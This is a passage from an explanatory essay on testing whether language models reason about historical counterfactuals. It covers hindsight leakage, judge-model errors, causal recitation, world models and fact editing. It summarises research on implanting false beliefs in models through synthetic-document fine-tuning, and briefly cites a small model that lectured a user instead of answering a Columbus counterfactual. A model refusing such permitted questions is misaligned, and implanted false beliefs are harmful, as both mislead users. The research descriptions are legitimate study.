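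Yanjie He attributes this to where the reasoning starts. The prompt asks the model to list the main ways the policy could affect the outcome. For the daycare fines, the most obvious is that a fine makes lateness expensive, so parents arrive on time. If the model leaves out guilt or gives it too little weight, every later step can be valid and the answer still wrong. When the obvious mechanism is the true one, writing it down makes the answer more reliable. Taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy on the counterintuitive two-sided cases only from 69% to 71.9%, so the models were mostly repeating the same mistakes.

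The wording of the questions probably also plays a part. They ask about a world without the policy, so the right answer is the reverse of the policy's effect. For example, the fines increased lateness, so the right answer is "decrease", but a model that remembers the study and answers about the fines themselves will say "increase". This mistake could explain why, before adjusting for the prompt, the models did no better on obvious two-sided cases (68.2%) than on counterintuitive ones (69%). It could also explain why step-by-step reasoning helped so much on the obvious cases, since a model that writes out both worlds is less likely to confuse them.

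A tester could separate the two explanations by asking each question both ways, for example what the fines did to lateness and what would have happened without them. If a model answers "increase" to both, it has the fact right but the counterfactual wrong. If it answers "decrease" and then "increase", its answers are consistent, but it is wrong about what the fines did.

Knowing the study didn't seem to be enough to get the answer right. The daycare experiment is among the most cited in behavioural economics, and across the 40 cases, citation count had no detectable relationship with accuracy. The models' average was higher than the scores of three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine, who got 63% to 65% of the cases right.

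### From known answers to 1914

Formal problems are most useful for testing whether a model can work out the effects of a change once the causes are specified. If a model can't solve the Ziklo puzzle, there is little reason to trust its account of a war that needed both alliances and a triggering event. A model that solves it may still be wrong about what caused the war, because the causes, which a historian would have to find, are given in the puzzle. Failure is also hard to interpret, because the made-up names may add to the difficulty.

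Simulations can test probabilities, which the other two methods can't do well, and some of the errors they reveal also appear outside games. In Freeciv, 55.8% of outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded the level that models had given them a 25% chance of exceeding. Lee and colleagues found that models also set their upper estimates too low when forecasting historical measles cases in the United States. Models that do well on the simulated worlds also tend to forecast real events well, with rank correlations of about 0.9 for two of the three forecasting tests in the study. General ability may explain much of this link, which was no longer clear after the researchers adjusted for it.

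But Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, while questions about July 1914 depend on people who misread telegrams, worried about their reputations and changed their minds after a funeral. A tester can learn from Freeciv that a model gives too much weight to a new fact, but not whether it understands how someone like Conrad von Hötzendorf made decisions.

Policy studies involve real people, and German reunification is a large historical event. Economists estimated how West Germany's economy would have done without reunification by comparing it with a weighted mix of similar countries. That method can't be used for July 1914. Like a drug trial, a study of many daycare centres measures only an average effect. Most of these results were published years ago, and Yanjie He deliberately chose studies prominent enough to be in the models' training data. Studies published after a model's training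 ended would be a fairer test of whether it can work out an effect it has never read about.

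## Finding out why an answer went wrong

Suppose a tester gives a model the Sarajevo premise, asks who would have succeeded Franz Joseph, and records a reversion because the model answered "Karl". This answer could have several causes. The model may never have learned that Franz Ferdinand was the heir. It may have learned this but recall Karl's actual accession more strongly. It may have treated the premise as a mistake and answered about the real 1916. Or the answer may have been good, and a judge model graded it incorrectly. In longer answers, a model may also be repeating an alternative history from its training data. To tell these causes apart, the tester has to change one thing at a time and ask again.

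### Does the model know the history?

Models know school history much better than specialist history. *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on Seshat, a databank about more than 600 past societies. A question might ask whether a certain society had writing in a certain period, with the possible answers "present", "absent", "inferred present" and "inferred absent", the last two for cases with only indirect evidence. Scores ranged from 33.6% for Llama 3.1 8B to 46.0% for GPT-4 Turbo, and guessing would score 25%. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 95.8% on a high-school world history test.

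Part of the difficulty was judging how direct the evidence was. But when the only choices were "present" and "absent", the models still scored just 58% to 63%, where guessing would score 50%. Their knowledge was also uneven. GPT-4 Turbo scored 55.3% for the years 8000 to 6000 BCE but only 38.7% for 1500 to 2000 CE. These models are long out of date, but the pattern is a reason to check a model's knowledge of each period instead of assuming that it knows recent history best.

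In April 2026, Gao and colleagues reported low scores for newer models on the history of China's imperial examinations. Of 18 models, Qwen3-235B did best on questions about terms, facts and historical reasoning, with 28 points out of 100. Gemini 3 Pro scored 27, and GPT-5.2 scored 14 when it could reason before answering. The best models were competitive with about 20 history professors and doctoral students on historical reasoning and on writing examination essays, but historians who could consult books did far better at defining terms and answering factual questions. So on this topic, missing facts seem to have held the best models back more than poor reasoning did. One exception was reconciling conflicting accounts, where no model met more than about 23% of the marking criteria.

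Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five history tests and found that scores collapsed when the questions had not leaked into the models' training data, when they covered the whole world and not just the West, and when they required open-ended answers. Hutchinson concludes that historical reasoning is beyond current models. The journal accepted the article in January 2026, so this conclusion does not cover models released since. The comparison is still a reason to treat a high score on a well-known multiple-choice test as weak evidence that a model has the facts for an unusual premise.

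Asking for the underlying facts without the premise, as in the controls described earlier, shows which facts the model can't state. To find facts that it can state but fails to use, the tester adds the missing link to the prompt ("Franz Ferdinand was the heir to the throne") and asks again. If the answer changes from "Karl" to "Franz Ferdinand", the model had failed to recall the link but could reason from it. Adding the fact by hand is better than letting the model search for it. In Gao and colleagues' tests, adding passages from a search program helped less on average than telling the model to answer as a historian, apparently because the search collections held few good ancient sources.

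### Can the model set the outcome aside?

A model may know every relevant fact and still base its answer on what actually happened. Researchers have mostly studied this problem, called hindsight leakage, in forecasting. Testing a model's forecasts on past events is quick, but the results are valid only if the model can answer as though it didn't know the outcomes.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* prompted three models to act as if their knowledge ended on a certain date. The models did so for about 82.5% of direct questions, such as who was president, but for only 19.2% of questions about knock-on effects. For example, a model whose knowledge ends in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, as originally planned. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3 succeeded on about 70% and 50% of the knock-on questions, compared with 14% to 20% for GPT-4o.

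Ignorance can't explain such failures. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) used only events that the model could date correctly. They told Llama 3.3 70B that its knowledge ended in the year of an event or up to nine years earlier, then asked whether the event had ever occurred. It correctly answered "no" 72% of the time, and 89.5% of the time when it first restated its cutoff date and then recalled some relevant facts with their years.

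On questions about knock-on effects, restating the date raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 64.6%, but adding "Let's think step by step" lowered it to 25.1%. Asai and colleagues suspect that unguided reasoning brings up later events. The reasoning models in the earlier study did well, perhaps because they were trained to reason, not just prompted to. With a historical counterfactual, a tester can have the model restate the premise before it answers, and compare the result with a plain run and a step-by-step run.

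Reading a model's reasoning won't show whether hindsight affected the answer. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some questions were resolved before any model's training ended, and others only after every model's training had ended. The models did much better on the first group. The instruction removed 48% of that advantage overall, 91% on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Reasoning models kept a larger advantage than the others, even though 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events.

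Human forecasts suggest that greater difficulty doesn't explain the models' larger errors on the later questions. People's average squared error, using only predictions from each question's first two weeks, was 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones. The models' errors were 0.11 and 0.24. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) also uses forecasts made at the time to separate leakage from difficulty. Nobody collected such forecasts in July 1914, so testing historical counterfactuals requires another method.

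*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) varies the date given with the same economic statistics. Fifteen models made predictions from a month's statistics, with prompts that gave the true date, no date, or a date five and a half years off. If a model's predictions become gloomier when calm figures are labelled "October 2008", it must be drawing on its memory of the financial crisis, because the figures are the same. Jia found this effect in all six models from 2026, four of the five from 2025, and none of the three from 2024 that allowed a measurement.

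The tester can make a similar comparison with the invented case of King Aldric by also writing a version of the Sarajevo question that states every fact the answer needs, including who the heir was, what he signed when he married, and who actually became emperor. If the model correctly names Joren in the Aldric version but still answers "Karl" in the Sarajevo version, its memory of the real outcome probably caused the error.

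For an open question, such as what would have followed an air strike on Cuba, the tester can compare forecasts with and without the names and dates. Part of any difference will be legitimate, because the names "Kennedy" and "Khrushchev" also let the model use relevant facts about the two men. If the forecast shifts towards the actual peaceful ending when the names and dates are included, the shift is suspicious only if the model can't support it with evidence from before the point of divergence.

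The question itself can also give away the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can work out that the answer is "no", because the tester already has the answer and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. The Sarajevo question about a general European war "by the end of 1918" has a related flaw, since the real war ended in 1918. Asking about several dates, such as 1916, 1918 and 1922, would weaken the hint.

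Search tools also leak information from after the cutoff. When Paleka and colleagues searched the web for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. Some researchers try to remove leaks after the model has answered. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), a program flags any evidence in an answer that may postdate the cutoff, and the model answers again without it. A tester could use the same method for facts that a counterfactual premise rules out, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that hindsight can shape an answer without adding any evidence that a program could flag.

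### Is the model repeating a familiar story?

A model can also depart from actual history without reasoning from the premise. Wilkens notes that much of the alternative history written in the late 2000s and early 2010s was about the American Civil War and the Second World War. Models have probably been trained on many accounts of an Axis victory, including Philip K. Dick's 1962 novel *The Man in the High Castle*, in which Germany and Japan occupy the United States. A model asked what would have followed if Germany had captured Moscow in 1941 might describe Japanese officials governing San Francisco. The premise gives no reason to expect that, so the model may be borrowing from the novel.

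To check, the tester can add a detail that conflicts with the familiar story, such as "Suppose also that Japan never attacked the United States." A model reasoning from the premise should drop the occupation or explain how it came about anyway. If the answer still puts the officials in San Francisco with no explanation, the model is reciting the story.

The tester can also compare a famous premise with an obscure one that has the same structure. Prince Baudouin of Belgium, a nephew of King Leopold II, died of an illness in January 1891. His father died in 1905, so when Leopold died in December 1909, Baudouin's younger brother Albert became king. If Baudouin had recovered and Leopold had still died in 1909, Baudouin would have succeeded him. A model that answers "Albert" has reverted to actual history. The reasoning is much the same as for Sarajevo, but far fewer people have written about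 Baudouin becoming king than about the archduke surviving.

Comparing scores on famous and obscure premises can be misleading. A model that recites should do better on famous premises, where it has more to recite, but a model that can't set aside the real outcome should do worse on them, because it has seen that outcome more often. If a model does both, its two scores could be equal and hide both problems. These opposite effects may also be why *Counterfactual reasoning* and newer studies disagree about whether famous facts are harder to override. It therefore helps to also change a detail in both the famous and the obscure premise.

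### Does the model accept the premise?

Some models respond to a counterfactual by correcting it. *Distilling Instruction-following Abilities of Large Language Models with Task-aware Curriculum Planning* (2024) compares small models on questions including "What if Christopher Columbus had not discovered the Americas?" One model began to answer, then advised the user to acknowledge the inaccuracies and harmful narratives about Columbus instead of focusing on a counterfactual. The word "discovered" invited this correction, because people already lived in the Americas. "What if Columbus had never sailed west in 1492?" would test the same counterfactual without the disputed word.

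Models do have good reasons to resist some requests about history. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) collects 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, each with a factual account and a revisionist one that a government or movement has promoted. One is the Kyshtym disaster of 1957, when a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals. Soviet officials said nothing or called it a small industrial accident. Five medium-sized models wrote about the events in 11 formats, such as textbook passages and museum labels, and three judge models decided by majority vote whether each answer matched the factual account. When the prompts were neutral, 10.6% to 31.6% of answers did not match, depending on the model. When the prompts asked for the revisionist version, 80.7% to 96.9% did not match.

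The models in this study rarely resisted false history, so refusing the premise would probably not explain their errors on a counterfactual. But if developers train models to resist more, the models may also start to correct testers who write "Franz Ferdinand survived Sarajevo." A revisionist prompt asks a model to present something false as true, whereas a counterfactual asks it only to suppose something and reason from it. A good model would deny that the archduke survived but still work out what would have followed if he had. Testers should therefore measure both abilities, for example by following the counterfactual with a question about what really happened.

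Some of the "non-factual" answers had other causes. A model asked to write a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident of 1957 invented a dam breach that killed hundreds. The prompt didn't name Kyshtym, so the model may not have known which accident to describe. A grader who saw only the label could easily mistake ignorance for an attempt to hide the real accident.

To find out whether a model accepts the premise, the tester can ask the same question in three ways:

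1. **As a bare statement:** "Franz Ferdinand left Sarajevo unhurt in June 1914. Who succeeded Franz Joseph?"
2. **As a supposition:** "Suppose that Franz Ferdinand had left Sarajevo unhurt in June 1914. Who would have succeeded Franz Joseph?"
3. **With the purpose spelled out:** "This is a question about an imagined history, not about what happened. Accept the premise and reason from it." The supposition follows.

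If "Karl" is common with the bare statement but rare with the other two, the model was probably correcting a claim it took to be false. If "Karl" is equally common in all three, the cause is probably something else. The third version shouldn't add that the archduke was really killed, because that reminder could itself make the model revert to what really happened.

### Is the judge model wrong?

Judge models also have stored knowledge, which can override the reference answers they are given. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 judge models by replacing the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones. The judges only had to decide whether an answer agreed with the reference, so an answer that matched the wrong reference should have passed. Judges often rejected such answers, especially when the new reference was a famous name, and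 more detailed instructions did not solve the problem. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the references were unrelated wrong answers, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

Most answers in a key for historical counterfactuals are false in actual history. A judge model that grades by actual history instead of the key could reject the correct answer "Franz Ferdinand" even with the key in its prompt, and the tester would blame the model that gave the answer.

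A tester can check a judge with planted errors, as in the control described earlier. In one setting of *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), leading judges missed more than half of the planted errors in numbers and in sequence. A judge that agrees with people on ordinary answers can still be unreliable. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), Llama 2 70B agreed fairly well with human graders but misjudged many dummy answers whose correct mark was obvious.

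Newer studies suggest two useful rules. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) credits a judge only if its stated reasons identify the planted error, because it could pick the better answer by luck. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) bars the model that writes the mistakes from using words such as "wrong" or "flawed", because they would reveal the mistakes.

For Sarajevo, the tester could take 20 good essays and make two versions of each, one with the planted sentence about Vienna's ultimatum, which reverts to actual history, and one with a harmless sentence ("In August, the Panama Canal opened to commerce"). If the judge reports a reversion in 14 of the 20 essays with the planted error and in 3 of the 20 with the harmless sentence, its detection rate is 70% and its false alarm rate is 15%.

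The tester can use these rates to correct the judge's later results. If the judge reports reversions in 26% of another model's essays, the true share is about (0.26 − 0.15) ÷ (0.70 − 0.15) = 20%. Rates estimated from twenty essays are rough, and real reversions may be subtler than planted ones, so historians should still read a sample.

### From symptom to cause

This table lists the tests in the order a tester should run them. Checking the judge comes first, because if the judge's mark is wrong, there may be no error to explain.

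| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The mark doesn't fit the answer | The judge model relies on its own knowledge instead of the key | Read the answer by hand; plant errors in good answers |
| The model also gets the underlying facts wrong | Missing history | Ask for each fact without the premise, then add the missing fact to the prompt |
| The answer disputes the premise or describes the real event | The model doesn't accept the premise | Say that the case is imagined, and compare wordings |
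| The model knows the facts and accepts the premise, but gives the real outcome | Hindsight leakage | State all the facts, then repeat the question with invented names |
| A detailed story has little connection to the premise | A memorised alternative history | Change a detail that the story depends on; try an obscure premise |

In an invented example, a tester asks a model ten times who would have succeeded Franz Joseph, and the judge model marks six answers as reversions. The tester reads those six by hand and finds that one says "Franz Ferdinand, since he was still the heir", which is correct. The other five say "Karl" and are real errors.

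Without the premise, the model names Franz Ferdinand as the heir in June 1914 in ten out of ten conversations, and it can describe his marriage settlement, so the error probably doesn't come from missing historical knowledge. When the tester explains that the case is imagined, the model still answers "Karl" five times out of ten, so it probably isn't rejecting the premise. When the tester puts every relevant fact into the prompt, the model answers "Karl" four times out of ten, which is too small a change to show that recall was the problem.

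Then the tester asks about King Aldric, with the same facts and invented names, and the model gives the right answer all ten times. If the model were equally reliable on both versions, a gap of ten to six would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so the tester repeats each version 20 more times. The model gets all 20 Aldric questions right and 12 of the 20 Sarajevo questions. The totals are 30 out of 30 and 18 out of 30, a gap that is very unlikely to be chance. The model can apply the rule of succession and has every fact it needs, and a short, direct question like this is unlikely to prompt a memorised story. The best explanation is therefore hindsight leakage, in which the model's memory of Karl's accession affects its answer.

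## What the failures show about a model's knowledge of the world

The model in the last example had the relevant facts and could apply the rules of succession, yet it often named Karl as Franz Joseph's successor. There are three main explanations for failures like this. Language models may hold only associations between words, with no knowledge of what causes what. They may have usable causal knowledge that a strong stored fact can override. Or the failures may mostly reflect how developers train models, and a model could learn the whole procedure of counterfactual reasoning with training.

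These explanations matter for deciding whether a language model has a world model, an internal representation that a system can use to work out the effects of changes.

### Do models know causes or only repeat them?

Air gets colder as you climb a mountain. A program could learn this from thousands of measurements of height and temperature, or from an encyclopedia article that states it. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, use this example to argue that language models learn about causes only from statements like the one in the article. They suspect that when a model answers a causal question correctly, it is reciting what someone wrote.

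Zečević and colleagues start from a theorem in Pearl's framework that observations can't settle causal questions without some assumptions about causes. For example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head. Chocolate might produce laureates, or wealth might produce both, and the figures fit either explanation. A language model's training text can supply the missing assumptions, because it includes statements about what causes what. Zečević and colleagues call this a loophole, since the theorem seems to imply that no amount of data could teach a model about causes. They doubt that a model that relies on it understands anything.

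That doubt matters less in history than in physics, because historians can't run experiments on royal successions either. They too learn from documents that Franz Ferdinand's children could not inherit the throne. A tester can find out whether a model applies the written rule to a case that no text describes.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks that models did well and changed a rule in each. Models had to add numbers in base 9 (where 14 + 17 is 32), run programs in a version of Python that counts from 1 instead of 0, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. These tasks change a rule rather than an event, but as in historical counterfactuals, the method still works and the familiar answer is wrong.

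Wu and colleagues also checked that the models had understood each change, for example by asking which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 and three other models of the time usually did better than chance on the changed tasks, but consistently worse than on the ordinary ones. On arithmetic, some fell from near-perfect scores to almost zero.

The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. That suggests memory played a part. But the models that did best on the ordinary tasks mostly did best on the changed ones too, so some of their skill carried over. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

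*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) looked for recitation in newer models by replacing the names in causal questions with symbols, such as X₁ for "smoking" and X₂ for "cancer". This table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost.

| Test | Five small models | Nine larger models |
|---|---|---|
| CLadder, questions about interventions | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| CRASS, everyday counterfactuals | 27.0 | 29.6 |
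| e-CARE, everyday causes and effects | 11.1 | 18.0 |

On CLadder, the small models lost the most on familiar topics, such as vaccines (21.3 points) and smoking (12.1 points). They lost almost nothing on questions whose names were already nonsense words, so familiar names had been helping them.

The larger drops on CRASS and e-CARE are weaker evidence. In these tests, Yu and Zhou replaced every noun with a placeholder. A question about a glass falling on a stone floor would become one about X₁ falling on an X₂ X₃, which a person couldn't answer either. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning. When Clarke and colleagues let GPT-5.5 reason first, it scored 94% on CLadder-style counterfactuals, and the surface clues they identified did not explain that score.

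A model that scores 94% on such questions probably knows more than associations between words. A weaker claim is more plausible: models learn causal facts from text, so their causal knowledge is patchy, and they apply it less reliably when the names or rules are unfamiliar.

### When a stored fact wins

A model that fails at base 9 may not know how to carry digits in another base, or it may know how and still default to the familiar answer. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Wu and colleagues analysed FOLIO, the set of logic problems told as stories, and found that models were right more often when the premises were true in the real world, and when a believable conclusion was valid or an unbelievable one was invalid. Neither the truth of the premises nor the believability of the conclusion affects whether an argument is valid.

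*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar effect in two small models. One model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and the other's from 64.2% to 36.0%, on problems with a rule that contradicted what they had memorised. The researchers read the models' reasoning and concluded that the models were reciting what they knew instead of applying the new rule. This is consistent with Yamin and colleagues' finding that models scored near chance when premises contradicted stored facts.

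Researchers can also look for the conflict inside a model, in its activations, which are the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Sutradhar and Roger used a tool called the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into the words they point towards. They put a false statement in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and had the model process an answer that treated the statement as true. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the lens's output far more often than they did without the statement. The model's stored knowledge was therefore still active, even though the prompt and the answer both contradicted it.

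Slocum and colleagues got a different result using simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones by a model's activations. They applied the classifiers to Llama 3.3 70B after a prompt had argued for a false claim, and the classifiers mostly labelled the claim as true. One likely reason is that Slocum and colleagues used the most persuasive of 20 prompts, whereas Sutradhar and Roger only stated the false fact. Stricter classifiers, which Slocum and colleagues tried on a smaller model, could still identify most of the false claims.

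A model answering a historical counterfactual should keep its stored knowledge of what happened. If it had no record of Franz Ferdinand's assassination, it could not answer "In reality, who succeeded Franz Joseph?" The error is letting that knowledge decide the answer when the question supposes that events went differently.

### Teaching the whole procedure

*Counterfactual reasoning*, the 2025 study with artificial data, shows that small models can learn all three of Pearl's steps. The data follow the equation y = βx + u, where u is a hidden amount that differs for every observation. Each prompt lists several pairs of x and y with the same β, points to one pair, and gives a new value of x. The model must predict what y would have been for that pair with the new x.

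Suppose the list shows that β is 2, and the prompt points to the pair x = 3, y = 7. The hidden amount must be 7 − 2 × 3 = 1. If x had been 5, y would have been 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. A model that ignored the hidden amount would answer 10.

The researchers trained several types of small neural network from scratch on such prompts. All of them learned the task, and a 12-layer transformer did best, with close to the lowest possible error. A transformer without attention, the mechanism that lets a model copy information from earlier in the text, did no better than always guessing the average. More layers and more varied training data both helped, even on test data from a different distribution.

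The method also worked for some curved relationships and for sequences that follow differential equations. The researchers present the sequences as preliminary evidence that models could write counterfactual stories. Going from sequences to stories is a big step, because a story has no formula from which to calculate its hidden circumstances. The prompt also contained all the relevant facts, and the training text had no competing answer like "Karl" for the models to override.

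In *CausalFlip*, Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) tested what models learn from causal questions when a misleading association is present. For example, a monsoon increases umbrella sales and also causes traffic jams. The correct answer to "Would higher umbrella sales cause traffic jams during a monsoon?" is "no", while the correct answer to "Does the monsoon increase both?" is "yes". Wang and colleagues trained a model on one question from each pair and tested it on the other, so a model that had merely linked umbrellas, jams and monsoons with "no" would get the second question wrong.

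Models trained only on the yes-or-no answers did poorly, and training on the intermediate causal steps improved their accuracy. But accuracy dropped when Wang and colleagues put irrelevant text in front of the written steps. It dropped less for models that had gradually learned to answer without writing the steps. So the models had learned from the worked steps, in part, how such reasoning usually looks.

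Training on counterfactuals also helped in the studies by Yamin and colleagues and by Vashishtha and colleagues. Neither group trained a model on historical premises, which would require it to recall most of the relevant facts and set others aside.

### Why good prediction is not enough

Engineers also use "world model" for a program that predicts what will happen next, such as the next few seconds of a video. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes models built to understand a situation from models built to predict, and warns that a program can generate realistic futures without representing the causes behind them.

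*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that prediction alone isn't enough to answer counterfactual questions about a particular case. In a simplified example, a coin toss decides whether a ferry takes the north or the south channel. Each crossing takes 10 or 20 minutes, depending on a current that nobody can see. The table shows two possible worlds, A and B.

| Hidden current | North channel, both worlds | South channel, world A | South channel, world B |
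|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, half of all days | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Type 2, half of all days | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |

The ferry's records would look the same in both worlds, because in each channel half of the crossings take 10 minutes and half take 20. Suppose that today the ferry went north and took 20 minutes. If it had gone south, it would have taken 20 minutes in world A and 10 in world B.

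A standard predictive model would answer 15 minutes, the average for the south channel, which is wrong in both worlds. It uses only what someone could have known before the ferry left, so it ignores the evidence that today's current was type 2. Even with this evidence, a model could not determine how a type 2 current affects a crossing by the south channel. More records wouldn't help, because the ferry never crosses by both channels in the same current. Pearl's coin-guessing game has the same structure, and the player can solve it only by knowing the rules.

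The proof also covers programs that generate realistic outcomes by simulating hidden circumstances. Such a program could match the records perfectly and still pair the wrong south crossing with today's north crossing.

Estimating a counterfactual outcome requires an assumption about how the hidden circumstance works. Suppose a current pushes a boat by about the same amount whichever way it heads. If a model predicts that the boat will end up 8 metres east and it ends up 11 metres east, the current added 3 metres. If the model predicts 2 metres east for a different heading, the best estimate for that heading is 2 + 3 = 5 metres. In four simulated environments, models with this correction explained 86–96% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes, up from 38–46%, with no further training.

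The assumption can also fail. Suppose boat engines deliver 80% of the requested power on average, but a worn engine delivers only 50%. At a request of 10 units, the model predicts 8 and the engine delivers 5, a shortfall of 3. Subtracting the same shortfall from the prediction for a request of 20 gives 16 − 3 = 13, but the worn engine would deliver 10.

A language model's training text is somewhat more useful than the ferry's records, because it includes descriptions of how things work as well as of what happened. Habsburg law specifies who inherits if the heir lives and who inherits if he dies, which is the link between the two worlds that the ferry's records lack. Zečević and colleagues describe this loophole, and here it helps the model. No text provides such a link for the question of whether a European war would have come anyway. A model that could perfectly predict what historians write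 about 1914 would have learned what they think, but nobody could check whether the historians were right.

### The car that disappeared

Zhang, Cui and colleagues found a similar problem in driving simulators (*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, 2026). Engineers give a video model the start of a recorded drive and a different action, such as accelerating, and treat the video it generates as what would have happened. In one recording, a red car comes out of a side street just after the actions differ. The generated video shows a plausible drive with no red car.

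The model had no information about the car because it received only the part of the recording before the change. To measure such errors, Zhang and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator that can replay the same scene with a different action. Predictions from two models of different types didn't match the replays. The researchers then took the rest of the recording, shifted what it showed to the new camera position, and had the models fill in only what the recording didn't cover. This recovered much of the missing content without retraining.

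Losing the red car is like overreach, because the driver's action gives no reason for the other car to vanish. A language model that answers "Karl" makes the opposite mistake by keeping too much of what happened later. In both cases, the model has to work out which later events the change affects. Zhang and colleagues made this easy by looking only a second or so ahead and having all other traffic behave as before. Over a longer period, other drivers would react, as governments would have in 1914.

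### How far a trained-in fact spreads

If a prompt can't always overcome a stored fact, a developer might train the new fact into the model instead. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) shows that the rational response to such a change is often unclear. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau come from the same country, should it conclude that both are American or both Canadian? The answer depends on what else the model believes, so two rational readers with different beliefs could disagree. Hase and colleagues also doubt that language models ever learn to revise their beliefs, because predicting the next word in a fixed set of texts never requires it.

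Researchers tested whether a language model revises related beliefs correctly after learning a new fact, using a small model trained from scratch on facts about an artificial world. In that world, a person's likely job depends partly on where they studied. Since the researchers had set the rules, they could calculate how a rational reader would revise every probability after learning a new fact. In one case, they trained the model to say that Grace Stone Coates had studied at San Salvador University. This should have changed her most likely job from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not update its answer accordingly.

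After every such edit, the model repeated the new fact, but it correctly answered only 1% of the related questions whose answers should have changed. The test used one very small model and one editing method, so a larger model might do better.

Slocum and colleagues got much better results by training Llama 3.3 70B on tens of thousands of invented documents about each false fact. The trained models used the fact in related tasks. For example, one that had learned a false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Models given the false fact in a persuasive prompt applied it about as broadly, but they often dropped it when another model argued against it over several turns, while the trained models usually kept it.

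Facts that contradict basic knowledge were the exception. The model trained on the false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. In a separate analysis, Slocum and colleagues found signs that models may represent some implanted facts similarly to hypothetical scenarios.

The gap between these results and the 1% in the artificial world may come more from the training material than from the models' reasoning. Hase and colleagues trained on a single sentence, while Slocum and colleagues used documents based on detailed descriptions of a world where the fact was true, including some of its implications. A model could therefore learn some of the consequences directly from the documents, as one would expect from the "causal parrots" argument. To measure inference, a tester would have to ask only about consequences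 that no training document mentions.

Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to accept any fact in a marked part of its prompt, using documents about up to 10,000 false facts, and tested it on others. The share of answers that relied on the new fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. In the trained model, the Jacobian lens no longer showed words like "false" when the prompt contained a false fact. When repeatedly challenged, however, the model gave up its new beliefs more easily than models trained on one fact at a time.

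The 9% is misleading as a measure of counterfactual reasoning. The original model often used the fact but almost always said that it came from the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger counted that as a failure because they wanted the model to believe the fact. A tester of historical counterfactuals would want the model to attribute the fact to the prompt, since an answer that begins "Under your premise, Franz Ferdinand would have..." shows that the model is supposing the premise rather than believing it.

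Belief and supposition can also lead to different correct answers, as with the two sentences about Oswald and Kennedy. A model that believed Franz Ferdinand left Sarajevo unhurt, but still knew that Karl took the throne in 1916, would be right to answer "Karl". So tests of implanted facts can't replace tests that ask a model to suppose something, though they show how far new information spreads through it.

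### Telling the explanations apart

A model may hold only associations, or it may have usable causal knowledge that a stored fact sometimes overrides. A tester can compare how the model would behave in each case.

| Test | Only associations | Usable knowledge, sometimes overridden |
|---|---|---|
| King Aldric, with invented names | Many errors, because no text gives the answer | Mostly right |
| Aldric again, with one rule changed | Often the same answer as before | A new answer that fits the new rule |
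| Sarajevo, with every relevant fact in the prompt | Errors of several kinds | Errors that mostly name the real successor |
| An obscure premise, such as Prince Baudouin's survival | Worse than Sarajevo | Better than Sarajevo |

For the second test, the tester could add that Joren had a daughter, Mira, and never signed away his children's rights. Mira, not Tomas, would then be next in line after him. The last test is the least reliable because the effects of recitation and hindsight can cancel out.

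The invented model from the last section fits the right-hand column. A real model might fit one column for royal successions and the other for economic policy, so the tester should run the comparison separately for each subject.

Testing whether a model can learn the procedure requires a training experiment. A developer could train a model on counterfactuals about elections, then test it on successions, treaties and battles. If it had learned a general procedure, its reversion rate should fall on the new subjects too, while its overreach rate stays the same. It should also still answer "Karl" when asked who really succeeded Franz Joseph. If reversion fell but overreach rose, the model would have learned only to change its answers more often, as Yamin and colleagues' small fine-tuned model seems to have done.

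Tools like the Jacobian lens could show where a wrong answer comes from. The Gore premise is useful here because it names neither Joe Lieberman nor Dick Cheney. Suppose a model answers that Cheney would have been vice president in March 2003, but "Lieberman" appears in its activations before it answers. That would suggest the model had found the right consequence, but the stored fact then overrode it. The tester would also need to ask who was really vice president in 2003, in a prompt that mentions Gore's campaign. If "Lieberman" appears just as strongly there, Gore's name alone may have triggered it.

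## What the failures show about planning

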